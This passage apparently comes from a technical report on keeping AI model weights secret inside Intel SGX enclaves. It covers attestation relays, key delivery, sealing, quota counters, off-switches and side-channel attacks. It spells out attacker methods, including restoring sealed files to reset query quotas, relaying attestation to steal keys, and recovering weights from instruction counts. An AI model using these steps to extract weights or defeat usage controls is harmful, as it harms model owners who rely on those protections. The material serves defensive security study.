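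An attacker who can read a private key out of an enclave can often read the weights in the same way, so the relay may add little on that one machine. But a key that leaks once, through a flaw that lasts a few minutes, can let the attacker obtain weights that had not yet arrived when it leaked. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines (2026)* also points out that the attacker can keep the genuine service running so that everything appears normal. With a model, the attacker would copy the weights' key and then pass it on to the real enclave. The customer would get its answers, and the owner would have no reason to suspect a theft.

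Whether a model owner is exposed thus depends mainly on its protocol:

- If the quote contains only a challenge, the owner is exposed to any dishonest host. The host already runs the genuine enclave and controls its network connection, so it needs no flaw in the hardware.
- If the quote also contains a public key that the enclave generated, the attacker has to steal the private key or compromise a machine that the owner would accept.
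- If the owner uses RA-TLS as Intel designed it, which Lee and colleagues did to deliver their decryption key, it should add a fresh challenge and a check of the machine's identity.

The formal analysis of relays covers connections in which the enclave acts as the server. Its results do not automatically apply when the enclave contacts the owner's key server, although a host can still try to impersonate the enclave in that case.

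### Proposed defences

Sardar and colleagues recommend moving to post-handshake attestation, and argue that the quote must depend on the connection's shared secret. For example, both sides can derive a value e from that secret, and the enclave can put SHA-256(n ‖ e) in its quote. In a relay attack, the owner's connection to the attacker has the value e₁, and the attacker's connection to the enclave has the value e₂. The enclave computes its quote from e₂, but the owner expects e₁, so the check fails. A stolen private key does not help, because it lets the attacker pose as the enclave in a handshake but not choose what the real enclave puts in its quote. Privasys, one of the affected vendors, switched to this approach in September 2026. The defence does not stop an attacker who can read the enclave's memory while the connection is open.

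To guard against diversion, the owner can record the identifier of each customer's server at installation and reject quotes from all others. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* similarly adds proof that the machine belongs to a particular organisation. Both measures prevent a stranger with a compromised server from collecting the weights, but neither helps against a customer that attacks its own registered server.

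Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, attributes the flaw to how these protocols connect attestation to the network, not to the hardware, and recommends completing attestation before provisioning any secrets. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, a vendor whose product works this way, but the advice suits model weights well. An owner has only one short secret to deliver, the key to the encrypted weights, and can encrypt it directly to the public key in an accepted quote. Only the holder of the matching private key can then decrypt it, regardless of who is at the other end of the TLS connection. The enclave should generate a new key pair for every challenge and erase the old one, so that a private key leaked during an earlier start cannot decrypt a later delivery.

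## Delivering, storing and metering the weights

Once attestation succeeds, the owner knows which program is running and on what processor. The fourth premise is that the weights then reach only that program and stay protected when stored. The owner may also want to limit how much a customer uses the model or revoke the customer's access.

### AIGovTool, a worked case

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents AIGovTool, a demonstration that the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, developed with Mithril Security. It covers a model owner who leases a valuable model to a customer but does not trust the customer with the weights. It works as follows:

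1. The owner starts a server of its own and sets the number of queries the customer may make.
2. The customer starts the enclave on its own machine, which has a third-generation Xeon processor. The enclave contains the inference program but no model.
3. The enclave contacts the owner's server and proves its identity through attestation.
4. The two sides agree on an encryption key, and the owner sends the model over the encrypted connection.
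5. For each query, the enclave checks with the owner's server that the user still has some of the quota left. If so, it runs the model and returns the answer.
6. When the quota runs out, the enclave can request more, and the owner approves or refuses.
7. If the owner shuts down its server, the enclave gets no more approvals and every further query fails.

The demonstration ran COVIDNet and showed two refusals, one after the user exhausted the quota and one after the owner switched off its server. This shows that the controls work when nobody attacks them, but Mithril Security's presentation reports no attempt to get around them and no speed measurements. The Future of Life Institute concedes that the tool is not necessarily deployable as it stands, because it runs on ordinary processors and some hardware attacks still need countermeasures.

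AIGovTool builds on BlindAI, an earlier Mithril Security product for running models in SGX enclaves. BlindAI's security assumptions fit model leasing badly. Mithril Security's *Threat model* for BlindAI excludes attackers with direct access to the machine, but a customer who leases a model has that access. It also treats the data a client sends to the enclave as trustworthy, because in BlindAI the client owns both the data and the model. In AIGovTool, the prompts come from the customer, whom the model owner does not trust.

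Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023), of the security company Quarkslab, audited BlindAI's server and found one low-severity weakness and seven they rated informational. One of the seven was that requests to the quoting enclave always contained zero where a fresh random number would be better practice. The audit is reassuring about BlindAI's server code, but it did not cover the client. It also provides no evidence about AIGovTool's quota or off-switch, because BlindAI had neither.

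BlindAI is no longer maintained, so it no longer gets the quick updates its threat model relied on to deal with newly discovered flaws in the libraries inside the enclave. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to AIGovTool's code to 30 November 2023, the day of the announcement. An owner could copy the design but should not deploy the software.

### Sending the weights or sending a key

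AIGovTool sends the whole model over the attested connection. This is simple and leaves no weights on the customer's disk, but the owner has to send everything again after each restart. Sending a 70-billion-parameter model with 140 GB of weights takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second and over three hours at 100 megabits per second.

Alternatively, the owner can ship the weights once as an encrypted file and send only the key after each restart. Zhu's *Protecting PyTorch Inference models with Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX)* describes such a system, which Intel tested on Alibaba's cloud. The owner encrypts the weights and uploads them to the cloud server. When PyTorch starts in its enclave, it requests the model's key from a key service, which runs in its own enclave and stores the keys of all models. The service sends the key over a channel secured by attestation,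 and the PyTorch enclave decrypts the weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the same steps in the same order for models that run on GPUs.

The host can record the encrypted weights whether they arrive over a TLS connection or in a stored file. A modern TLS connection uses temporary keys that both sides erase afterwards, so a recording is useless unless someone steals those keys during the session. The key to a stored file has to work for as long as the owner uses the file, so a leak two years later still exposes the weights. The owner can limit the damage by encrypting the model separately for each customer, so one leaked key opens only one customer's file.

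The file also needs protection against tampering. The enclave decrypts a large file in small pieces, so each piece should have its own authentication tag, calculated from its contents, its position in the file and the model version. Without the position and version, the host could swap two pieces or substitute a piece of an older model encrypted with the same key.

A key service is a more attractive target than any single inference enclave because it holds the keys to every model. It also has to apply the full acceptance rule for attestation, not just check the signatures. The service needs an enclave to protect it from the host operator if it runs in the same cloud as the model, as in Intel's design, but not if the model owner runs it on their own premises.

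Zhu writes that only "the output result of an operator" is visible outside the enclave. An operator is one step of the model's calculation, such as a matrix multiplication. If this means every operator and not just the last, the design has a serious leak. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the host can see x and y. After 4,096 linearly independent inputs, the host can arrange the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Then Y = WX, and therefore

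W = YX⁻¹

A few long prompts could supply enough inputs for the host to recover the weights. Rounding would make the recovered weights slightly inexact, but the host could reduce the error by collecting more data. An enclave that protects weights should therefore keep all intermediate results inside and release only the final answer.

### Sharing a key among several enclaves

A busy service needs many copies of the inference enclave, and starts and stops them as demand changes. *S3ML* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for managing these copies, built at Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. The system is meant to protect users' prompts, so it gives every copy the same private key for the service's TLS connections, because a user's request may go to any of them. The same procedure would also work for a key that decrypts the weights.

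S3ML has a key service that also runs in enclaves. Before using a model, a user verifies the key service through attestation and gives it the measurement of the approved inference program. The key service creates a key pair for that program's enclaves to share. Each new inference enclave then generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half to the key service with its attestation. If the measurement matches, the key service encrypts the shared private key with the temporary public key and returns it.

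In a system for weights, the owner would register the measurement, and any number of approved enclaves could then start without contacting the owner again. But if fifty machines hold the same key, an attacker needs to break into only one of them. The key service should therefore require the same patch level of all fifty, including any added quickly to meet peak demand.

The key service must not lose its own records, so it runs as several copies that share an encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. The first copy to start creates the key to this file, and later copies obtain it through attestation. A power failure that stops all copies at once would erase the key from memory, so each copy also saves it on its local disk using SGX's sealing mechanism.

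### How sealing works

Sealing encrypts data with a key that the enclave can derive again after a restart, without help from anyone outside the machine. The enclave runs the instruction EGETKEY, and the processor computes

K_seal = KDF(R, I, V, A, r)

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns its inputs into a key that looks random. The inputs are:

- R, a secret root key of the machine
- I, the identity to which the enclave binds the data
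- V, the security version numbers of the enclave and the processor
- A, the enclave's attributes, including the debug flag
- r, a random number that the enclave stores unencrypted next to the sealed data.

According to Intel (2016), R depends on a secret that the factory burns into each processor and that Intel does not keep. On a server with several processors, this secret is a root key that the processors generated together and share. The host can read r, but it cannot compute the key without R, which never leaves the processors unencrypted. If the host starts the same program in debug mode, A changes and EGETKEY returns a different key.

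The enclave encrypts its data with K_seal, erases the key and gives the ciphertext to the host to store. The encrypted weights of a 140 GB model can stay on the disk as they are, so the enclave needs to seal only the short key that decrypts them.

### Binding to the measurement or to the signer

The developer can choose either the enclave's measurement or its signer as the identity I. If the developer chooses the signer, the processor also includes the developer's product number.

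| | Bound to the measurement | Bound to the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that can open the data | Only the identical program | Any program with the same signer and product number, at the same or a higher security version |
| After an update | The owner has to send the key again | The new version opens the old data |
| What the owner has to trust | The one approved program | Everyone who can use the signing key |

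Binding sealed weights to the enclave's signer makes updates easy, but anyone who has the signing key can write a short enclave that unseals the weights and prints them, and sign it with the right product number. A customer who obtained the key from a careless or dishonest employee could run such an enclave on its own server without attacking the hardware. The standard sealing function in Intel's developer kit binds to the signer unless the developer chooses otherwise.

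Security version numbers protect newly sealed data from old programs. According to Intel's SGX developer guide, an enclave can request keys for its own version or earlier ones, but not for later ones. Suppose version 2 of an inference program has a bug that reveals its memory, and version 3 fixes it. Version 2 cannot open anything that version 3 has sealed. But the host can keep version 2 and the model key it sealed, and run them again later. Version 2 will recover the key and decrypt the weights, and the host can then exploit the bug to read them. Updating the program therefore does not protect a model whose key an earlier version has sealed.

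The same problem affects patches to the processor. An attested key release lets the owner refuse an outdated machine at every start. With a sealed key, the enclave restarts without contacting the owner, who may never learn that the customer stopped installing updates. For weights, it is usually safer not to store the key and to request it again at each start. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* describes a key server as an alternative to sealing for another reason, that sealed data cannot move to a different machine. S3ML has to start its key service on the same few machines each time because only they can open the sealed files.

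Sealing is still useful at a site with no outside connection, where the owner would otherwise have to send someone with a new key after every power cut. Binding to the measurement is the better choice there, because updates will be rare and someone has to visit to install them anyway.

### Restoring an old file

A sealed key never changes, so an old copy is as good as a new one. A sealed query count is different. Suppose the enclave enforces the quota by itself and saves the number of remaining queries on the customer's disk:

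1. In the morning, the enclave seals a file that says 100 queries remain. The customer copies it.
2. The customer makes 100 queries. The enclave seals a new file that says 0 remain and refuses to answer any more.
3. The customer stops the enclave, replaces the new file with the morning's copy and starts the enclave again.
4. The enclave derives the same sealing key, finds that the tag is correct and reads that 100 queries remain.

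After k repetitions, the customer has made 100(k + 1) queries. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) calls this a rollback attack, in which the host replaces stored data with an older version that is also authentic. It is the on-disk version of the replay attack on working memory, but it requires no equipment because the host only has to copy a file.

Encryption hides the number 100 from the customer, but the customer does not need to see it. The tag proves that the approved program wrote the file on this machine, which is true of both files. A developer, Sam5, asked on Intel's forum whether SGX guarantees that sealed data is the latest version, and was told that the processor does not directly provide this guarantee.

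The customer can also get extra queries without an old file. According to Intel's guide, the host can discard an enclave's request to save data and report that it succeeded, so the file always shows 100 queries remaining. The host can also start two copies of the enclave at once. Both derive the same key and read that 100 queries remain, so together they answer 200.

### Trusted counters

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only increase. If the counter is at 40 when the enclave saves its file in the morning, the enclave writes "version 40" into the file. With each query, the enclave raises the counter by one and saves a new file containing the updated number. After 100 queries, the counter is at 140. If the customer then restores the morning's file, the enclave finds that version 40 does not match the counter and does not start.

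The order of the steps matters if the power fails between them. If the enclave raises the counter before it saves the file, a failure can leave an honest customer with no valid file. If it saves the file first, it must hold back the answer until it has raised the counter. Otherwise, the customer could get the answer, cut the power before the counter goes up, and have a free query.

Intel once offered such counters, but they were slow and wore out. *CRISP* (2024), a paper on protected storage, reports that incrementing an SGX counter takes 80 to 250 milliseconds and that a counter lasts for about 1.05 million operations. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured 60 milliseconds on Windows. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports 13 increments a second, a rate that would wear out a counter in less than a day.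 An enclave could use the counter less often by deducting 50 queries from the quota at a time. The customer would then lose at most 50 queries in a power failure.

These counters are no longer an option for servers. They relied on a management chip that PCs have and server platforms lack, and Intel removed support for them from its Linux software even on PCs. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* suggests a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which some cloud providers use instead. *CRISP* describes TPM counters as also too slow and short-lived. The enclave must also reach the TPM through the host, so it has to verify that it is talking to the right chip and that the host has not altered the reply.

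The research system ROTE instead keeps the counter in the memory of several enclaves on different machines. This is much faster, but *Trust Management as a Service* describes it as less robust than a hardware counter. It is better suited to a cloud where different parties run the machines than to a customer's site, where one possibly dishonest party can restart them all.

Moving an enclave to another machine can also defeat a counter. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes an attack on an enclave whose stored data can move with it. The attacker keeps version 1 of the stored file while the enclave continues to versions 2, 3 and 4 on the first machine. On the second machine, the enclave starts a new counter. When the new counter reaches 1, it matches the old file, so the enclave accepts that file. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management*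 (2025) proposes transferring the counter's value with the enclave and stopping the enclave if the value does not load correctly.

### Approval by the owner's server

AIGovTool avoids the problem by keeping the count on the owner's server. The customer has no file to restore, and starting a second enclave does not raise the limit because both enclaves draw on the same quota. This is not necessarily slower than a local counter, since a message across the Atlantic and back takes about a tenth of a second, which is within the range of delays for the old SGX counters.

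For remote approval to be secure, the enclave must recognise the owner's server. Otherwise, the customer can set up a server that approves everything. The server's public key should therefore be part of the measured program, not of a configuration file that the host can replace. Each approval must also belong to one request, for example by repeating a random number from it, so that the host cannot record an approval and reuse it. A properly authenticated TLS connection that ends inside the enclave provides this.

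The owner's server learns when and how often the customer uses the model, though it does not need to see the prompts. A hospital might object even to this. The customer also depends on the server, since a fault at the owner's end stops the model for everyone.

Approving queries in blocks reduces this dependence. The server might grant 1,000 queries at once, and the enclave would keep the count of remaining queries only in its own memory. If the enclave restarts, it loses the rest of the block and has to request another. Because the count is never stored on disk, the customer cannot reset it by restoring an old file, though an attacker who can replay data in the memory modules might still be able to reset it.

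AIGovTool counts queries, which is reasonable for an image classifier. For a language model, one query can produce a single word or many pages, so counting tokens would be better. Limiting queries or tokens also makes it harder to copy the model through its answers. For example, copying a linear model takes one more query than the model has weights, so a quota below that number would prevent a complete copy.

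### What the off-switch can do

AIGovTool's off-switch is the same mechanism with a quota of zero. The enclave stops answering when the owner's server stops sending approvals, so the owner doesn't need to send a shutdown command that the customer could block. The program must also stop answering when it cannot reach the server. Otherwise, the customer could disable the switch by disconnecting the machine from the network.

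For the same reason, the switch rules out offline use, for example on a ship or a classified network. A ship could get authorization for 50,000 queries while in port. But if the enclave keeps the number of remaining queries only in memory, a power cut at sea ends the service until the ship returns, and if it stores the number on disk, it needs a trusted counter. The owner also cannot switch the model off until the queries run out.

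Intel (2022) describes a looser form of control in an add-on for OpenVINO, its software for running models. The owner issues a licence that can have an expiry date or limit the rate of use. When the customer loads the model, the program checks the licence with a licence server, which requires an internet connection. If the program does not repeat the check later, a customer can keep access by never restarting it. The program cannot enforce the expiry date on its own because an enclave has no reliable clock.

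Switching off the model also leaves its decrypted weights in the enclave's memory and any encrypted file on the disk. The developer could program the enclave to erase the weights after a refusal, but the host controls when the enclave's code runs and can pause it before the erasure. To keep the model from starting again, the owner has to refuse further key requests, but this has no effect if an earlier version sealed the key locally.

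The Future of Life Institute suggests that a country such as the United States could use this approach to lease advanced models to its allies. The off-switch would let the US end a lease if the ally misused the model through the enclave. It would not help if the ally had extracted the weights, because a copy outside the enclave runs in ordinary software that never contacts the owner's server. The owner might not notice the theft, since the ally could keep sending normal queries to the enclave while using the copy for everything else.

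## What the host can learn by watching the enclave run

The fifth premise is that the approved code does not reveal the weights through its outputs or behaviour. SGX hides the data an enclave reads and writes, but not which memory pages it uses or when. If the program's choice of pages depends on the weights, the host can infer the weights from the pages it uses.

### What the operating system can see

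Because the kernel manages the page tables, it can mark any enclave page as unavailable and wait for the page fault that occurs when the enclave uses it. The kernel then makes the page available again, and the enclave continues without detecting the fault. By repeating this, the kernel gets an exact, ordered list of the pages the enclave uses.

Wang, Chen and colleagues noted in *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* that almost all early defences addressed only these page faults. The kernel can also track which pages an enclave uses without causing faults. The processor sets a mark in the page table when a program reads or writes a page, and the kernel can check these marks while the enclave runs.

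A list of the pages an enclave uses is often harmless. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte weights fills 8,192 pages, and an ordinary matrix multiplication reads all of them in the same order for every input. The host learns the size of the layer but nothing about the numbers in it. The list can reveal something about the weights when the program branches, which means it chooses between two paths based on a value. If that value depends on the weights and the two paths use different pages, the host can tell from the list which path the program took.

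Pages are a coarse measure, since one page can hold about a thousand instructions. SGX-Step, an open-source research tool, gives the host finer detail by interrupting the enclave after every instruction (single-stepping). The host can then count the instructions the enclave runs on each page and tell apart two paths on the same page that differ by a single instruction.

### Why Intel leaves this to the programmer

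Van Bulck, a security researcher at KU Leuven, quotes Intel as calling side channels "the enclave developer's responsibility". One reason is that the operating system needs the page tables to share memory among programs, and uses their record of which pages were accessed to decide which ones to move out of memory.

*AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Intel and several universities, considers taking some of this control away. Moving an enclave's page tables into protected memory would require major hardware changes, and the kernel could still slow the enclave down by evicting its data from the caches. Turning the marks off while an enclave runs would interfere with the operating system's memory management. The processor also cannot identify which branches depend on secrets, but the programmer can.

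This division of work suits cryptography, where specialists write small libraries whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on the key. Constable and colleagues acknowledge that writing code this way is hard at scale and rare outside cryptography. An AI framework has far more code, and its developers have mainly tried to make it fast.

### Recovering the weights of a small network

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) used page accesses and instruction counts to recover weights from an SGX enclave in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*. Their attacker has administrator rights but no physical access to the machine. They know the program's source code and the model's architecture and can send the model any input, but do not need to see its answers. A customer running a leased model on its own server has all these powers if it knows the architecture.

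The researchers attacked a small network that predicts insurance costs from 11 numbers. Its first layer has 100 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the 11 inputs by its own 11 secret weights, adds a secret bias, and passes the sum z to an activation function, the exponential e^z. The layer has 1,200 secret numbers in total. The network ran in TensorFlow Microlite, a version of Google's TensorFlow for very small devices. It fits easily into an enclave because it needs few operating system functions.

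The exponential function, which came from Intel's developer kit, can finish in 11 ways, depending on z. If z is above about 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit number, and the function stops after 17 instructions. If z is below about −103.97, the result is too close to zero to represent, and it stops after 18. Between these thresholds, it mostly has to do the full calculation, which takes longer. The host can therefore learn which range z is in by counting instructions.

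A neuron with one input x, one weight w and a bias b shows how this reveals the weights. Here z = wx + b. Suppose that w is 2 and b is 0.72, which the attacker does not know. The attacker tries different inputs and finds that the instruction count changes at x = 44 and at x = −52.345. This gives two equations:

44w + b = 88.72

−52.345w + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 96.345w = 192.69, so w = 2 and b = 0.72. The attacker needs two different thresholds because one threshold gives only one equation for two unknowns.

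The attacker finds each of these inputs by repeatedly halving an interval. For the upper threshold, the attacker might start with the interval from 0 to 100 and try 50. If the function stops early, the input is below 50, so the attacker tries 25 next. After 20 such steps, the interval is only about 0.0001 wide.

A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns and needs 12 equations. For each equation, the attacker sets ten inputs to small random values and varies the remaining one. The number of times the attacker has to run the model is

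Q = P × N × S

where P is the number of unknowns per neuron, N the number of neurons and S the number of steps in each search. For the insurance network with 20 steps, this is 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 runs, plus some to find the sign and rough size of each weight first. A log in the paper shows 1,439 runs in 953 seconds. At that rate, 24,000 runs would take about four and a half hours.

The attack recovered the whole first layer, though some of the numbers were only approximate. The average error was 0.8% after 20 steps per search and 0.04% after 55, the limit of 32-bit numbers. The largest error was 450% after 20 steps and still about 15% after 55. The researchers suspect rounding problems, especially for neurons with very small weights, and found that a few extra equations per neuron reduced the largest errors.

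Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker can reach them only through the earlier layers. Spielman and colleagues tried the attack on a second network, which multiplies two numbers and uses the sigmoid function, whose output is always between 0 and 1. This time the leak came from TensorFlow's own code rather than the exponential function. That code handles inputs above about 16.6 and below −9 separately, which was enough to recover the first layer.

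The second layer receives only values between 0 and 1, so its sums rarely reach such high thresholds. The researchers used thresholds closer to zero and found 35 equations for the first neuron, which has only five unknowns. They still could not solve for the weights because they did not know the signs of the threshold values. An attacker might get around this by solving five of the equations with each of the 32 possible combinations of signs and testing each solution on the other 30, although a solution with every sign reversed would also pass.

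### Which libraries leak

Spielman and colleagues also examined the activation functions in several widely used frameworks. They looked for branches and memory accesses that depend on the input, with these results:

| Framework | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite on Linux | No leak found | Leaks | No leak found | No leak found |
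| TensorFlow on Linux | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
| PyTorch on Linux | No leak found | Not applicable | Leaks | Depends on the processor |

The table's good results are mostly accidental. ReLU returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. TensorFlow Microlite's version had no branch when compiled with the default settings, but the same source code produced one with optimisation switched off, and the host could then tell positive values from negative ones. The larger frameworks often use vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, and their developers avoid branches in that code because branches slow it down.

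PyTorch's softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is safe only if the library detects that the processor has certain vector instructions. An SGX enclave normally has to ask the host whether the processor has them. A dishonest host can say it doesn't, and PyTorch will then use the version that leaks. The developer should hard-code the safe version when building the program. TensorFlow's exponential should also be checked, because the paper lists it as safe but says elsewhere that it calls the standard Linux library directly.

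### Would this work on a large language model?

A large language model meets some of the conditions for this attack. Its framework is usually open source, and the host can infer at least part of its architecture from the sizes of its layers. It also uses several functions based on exponentials, including softmax. Other conditions are much harder to meet:

- **Free choice of inputs.** The attacker needs to adjust a number in tiny steps. A language model accepts only tokens, and turns each one into a fixed list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the attacker can choose among 32,000 lists but cannot move smoothly from one to another.
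- **Large sums.** Transformers, the usual design for language models, rescale the numbers before most layers, so extreme thresholds such as 88.72 are difficult to reach. Spielman and colleagues expect rescaled or rounded inputs to defeat their fast search and leave only a slower one that recovers some of the weights.
- **Code with branches.** Fast inference software relies heavily on vector instructions. An attacker needs at least one function that leaks in the exact version that the owner compiled.
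- **A manageable number of runs.** A common 7-billion-parameter model has layers with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 neurons. By the formula above, one such weight matrix would take about 900 million runs. At the speed of the insurance network, that is 19 years, and a language model runs far more slowly. A better search could reduce the number, since each run shows the branches of all neurons at once.

Spielman and colleagues left transformers to future work, and no one seems to have published a recovery of a transformer's weights from page accesses. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports recovering language model weights, but from systems that keep only part of the model inside a TEE and reuse the same secret values to disguise the rest.

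Page accesses can reveal a language model's prompts and answers. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a model in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. The inference software saved time by skipping neurons whose output is zero, so the weights it read depended on the prompt. By watching the pages for 100 neurons in the first layer, the researchers reconstructed prompts and answers almost perfectly, while slowing the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

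Jo and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had the model's weights, so their attack threatens the users' privacy, not the secrecy of the weights. But the same shortcut could help an attacker who wants the weights. From each skipped neuron, the host can infer that the sum wx + b was not positive, which is the kind of information Spielman and colleagues used. With a threshold at zero, the attacker could recover a neuron's weights only up to a common factor, and would still face the difficulty of choosing inputs. Even so, an owner who wants to keep weights secret should avoid this optimisation until someone has studied the risk.

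Other parts of a language model leak text in similar ways. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes how an attacker on the same machine can reconstruct a model's output from traces in the processor's caches, because the program turns each token back into text by looking it up in a table. This hardly matters on a customer's own server, where the customer already knows the prompts and answers, but it matters much more when a cloud provider hosts the model for other people.

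### Flaws in the processor itself

The host can watch which memory pages an enclave accesses even when the processor works as Intel designed it. A processor flaw can be worse, because it may let the host read the enclave's data directly, however carefully the developer wrote the program, though Intel can usually fix such a flaw.

The best-known example is Foreshadow, which two research teams reported to Intel in January 2018 and made public that August. It exploited speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by running instructions before it has finished checking whether they are allowed. If a check fails, the processor discards the result.

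In Foreshadow, the attacker marked an enclave page as unavailable and then tried to read it. If the data was in the fastest cache (L1), the processor briefly used the real value in the attacker's next instructions before blocking the read. It then discarded the results, but those instructions had already loaded other data into the cache, and the secret value determined which data they loaded. The attacker could work out the secret by measuring which data was now quick to read.

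Foreshadow could expose weights and the keys that sign quotes, and a host with such a key could forge a quote for an enclave that did not exist. Van Bulck writes that Foreshadow completely undermines trust in unpatched SGX machines. *Memory Under Siege* (Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr, 2025), a survey of memory side channels, lists both hardware and software remedies. Intel issued microcode that clears the L1 cache when execution leaves an enclave, and changed the design of later processors. A verifier can recognise patched machines by their new patch level, as with other TCB recoveries.

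Microcode cannot fix every flaw of this kind. For one variant of Spectre, a related problem from the same year, Intel (2018) told developers that it had to be fixed in software and changed its SGX developer kit, so developers had to rebuild their enclaves. In such cases, the model owner has to stop accepting the old enclave's measurement, because a fully patched processor will still run the vulnerable program.

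Server processors have had several more flaws since then, including the interrupt controller error of 2022 and the Xeon 6 flaw of 2025 described earlier. Downfall, disclosed in 2023, affected third-generation Xeon Scalable processors. It leaked data from the vector registers, where inference programs keep weights while multiplying matrices. Intel released microcode for it.

The model owner should expect more such flaws during a server's lifetime. A short patching deadline doesn't protect weights that leak before the patch arrives. The owner can't detect such a leak through attestation, because the machine's patch status was valid at the time.

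### Code that does not reveal its secrets

The most thorough defence against side channels is a program that runs the same instructions and accesses the same memory whatever the secret values are. For ReLU, the program can compute m, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and return m × z. Processors can do this without a branch. For the exponential, the program can limit z to the range between the two thresholds and then do the full calculation every time.

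These changes should slow an ordinary network only slightly. A neuron with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 multiplications but only one activation, so a somewhat slower activation function adds little to the total computing time. Spielman and colleagues recommend such techniques but did not measure their overhead. Most of the work is checking the compiled program, because a compiler can add branches to branch-free source code. The developer has to repeat this check after each update.

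Hiding which weights a model uses slows inference much more when the model's speed depends on skipping work. According to Jo and colleagues, skipping inactive neurons can make inference up to twice as fast, but reading all the weights every time removes that gain. Many large models use a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few of several subnetworks, called experts. If a model normally uses two of eight experts, hiding the choice by running all eight would quadruple the work in that part of the model.

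An enclave can hide which token it is looking up by reading the whole token table each time. A table with 32,000 rows of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up about 262 MB, so this would add only about 2% to the 14 GB of weights that a 7-billion-parameter model already reads for each token.

Oblivious RAM hides a program's memory accesses by constantly moving data around, so that the host learns nothing useful from the access pattern. It would work even for programs that nobody has rewritten, but Spielman and colleagues consider its overhead prohibitive. Even branch-free code may leak information through its timing, because some processors take longer to process certain floating-point numbers, such as those very close to zero.

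An owner can also make the attack harder without rewriting the mathematics. The enclave could reject inputs outside a plausible range, such as an age of 10,000 in the insurance network. Limiting the number of queries also helps, since an attack with 24,000 runs would stand out at a small business. Spielman and colleagues see both measures as additions to secure code, not replacements for it, because a patient attacker may find another way to reach a threshold.

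### AEX-Notify and its limits

Constable and colleagues designed AEX-Notify to prevent single-stepping. SGX-Step works reliably because it slows the enclave's next instruction. The host changes a bit in the page table, which forces the processor to do extra work before it can run the instruction. In the researchers' measurements, this raised the time for an address lookup from about 27 processor cycles to 666, which gives the timer interrupt a much longer window in which to arrive.

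With AEX-Notify, an interrupted enclave runs a small handler before returning to its program. The handler works out what code and data the next instruction needs and loads them in advance. The instruction then runs so quickly that an interrupt is unlikely to hit it. The handler also adds a random delay and should prevent the host from telling whether the program has advanced.

Intel has added the necessary processor feature to SGX, and microcode can bring it to many older processors. The feature is optional, so the developer has to switch it on and include the handler in the enclave. Attestation shows whether the feature is on, and the owner can refuse to release the weights if it is off. Constable and colleagues built their handler for Intel's developer kit, so an owner who uses a library operating system should check that it includes the handler.

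AEX-Notify does not hide page accesses, as its designers state. Against the attack on the insurance network, it would keep the host from getting exact instruction counts, but the host could still see any branch that leads to a different page. TLBlur, a research proposal, extends the handler to also load the most recently used pages, so the host can no longer tell exactly which of them the program needs.

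*AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp et al., 2025) showed that the protection against counting is also incomplete. The researchers ran their own program on the same processor core as the enclave. Many Intel cores can run two threads at once (hyper-threading), and the threads compete for the core's resources. By measuring this competition, the researchers could usually tell whether an interrupt had hit the handler or the enclave's program. They also switched off the caches, which made the enclave program's instructions slow again.

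This broke AEX-Notify's guarantee that the program's progress stays hidden. The main guarantee held, because the attackers still could not step through the program one instruction at a time with certainty. But certainty is unnecessary when a secret stays the same, because an attacker can run the program many times and average the counts. With 40 measurements for each of two guesses, the researchers correctly identified a difference of one instruction about 70% of the time and a difference of six instructions about 95% of the time.

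The averaging makes attacks much slower. Dutly and colleagues needed about 3.5 million interrupts and eight hours to recover a six-letter secret word from a test enclave, compared with 73 interrupts and less than a second without AEX-Notify. With a second method, they recovered a cryptographic signing key in under six hours by watching more than 900,000 signatures.

They did not try to recover model weights, but averaging suits weights because they stay fixed between runs. If each of the 24,000 runs against the insurance network needed 40 repetitions, the total would be almost a million, and switching off the caches slows an enclave by a factor of 275 to 500. A determined customer might still accept that for a small, valuable model, but it makes an attack on a large language model, which was already impractical, even less practical.

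Dutly and colleagues ran their experiments on a PC processor, so the exact figures may differ on a Xeon. Turning off hyper-threading removes the shared core they used to observe the handler, and the owner can require this through attestation. But doing so reduces the whole machine's performance, and the researchers expect that attackers could find other ways to observe the handler's progress.

### Copying a model from its answers

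Even a perfect enclave cannot stop a customer from using the model's answers to train another model. The new model would have different weights, but it may do the same job well enough to replace the original.

Recovering the original weights from the answers is much harder. Spielman and colleagues cite 2016 work by Tramèr and others that needed about 100 queries per parameter and the model's exact probabilities for each answer. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would take 700 billion queries. The enclave attack by Spielman and colleagues needed about 20 queries per parameter and no answers, but it covered only the first layer.

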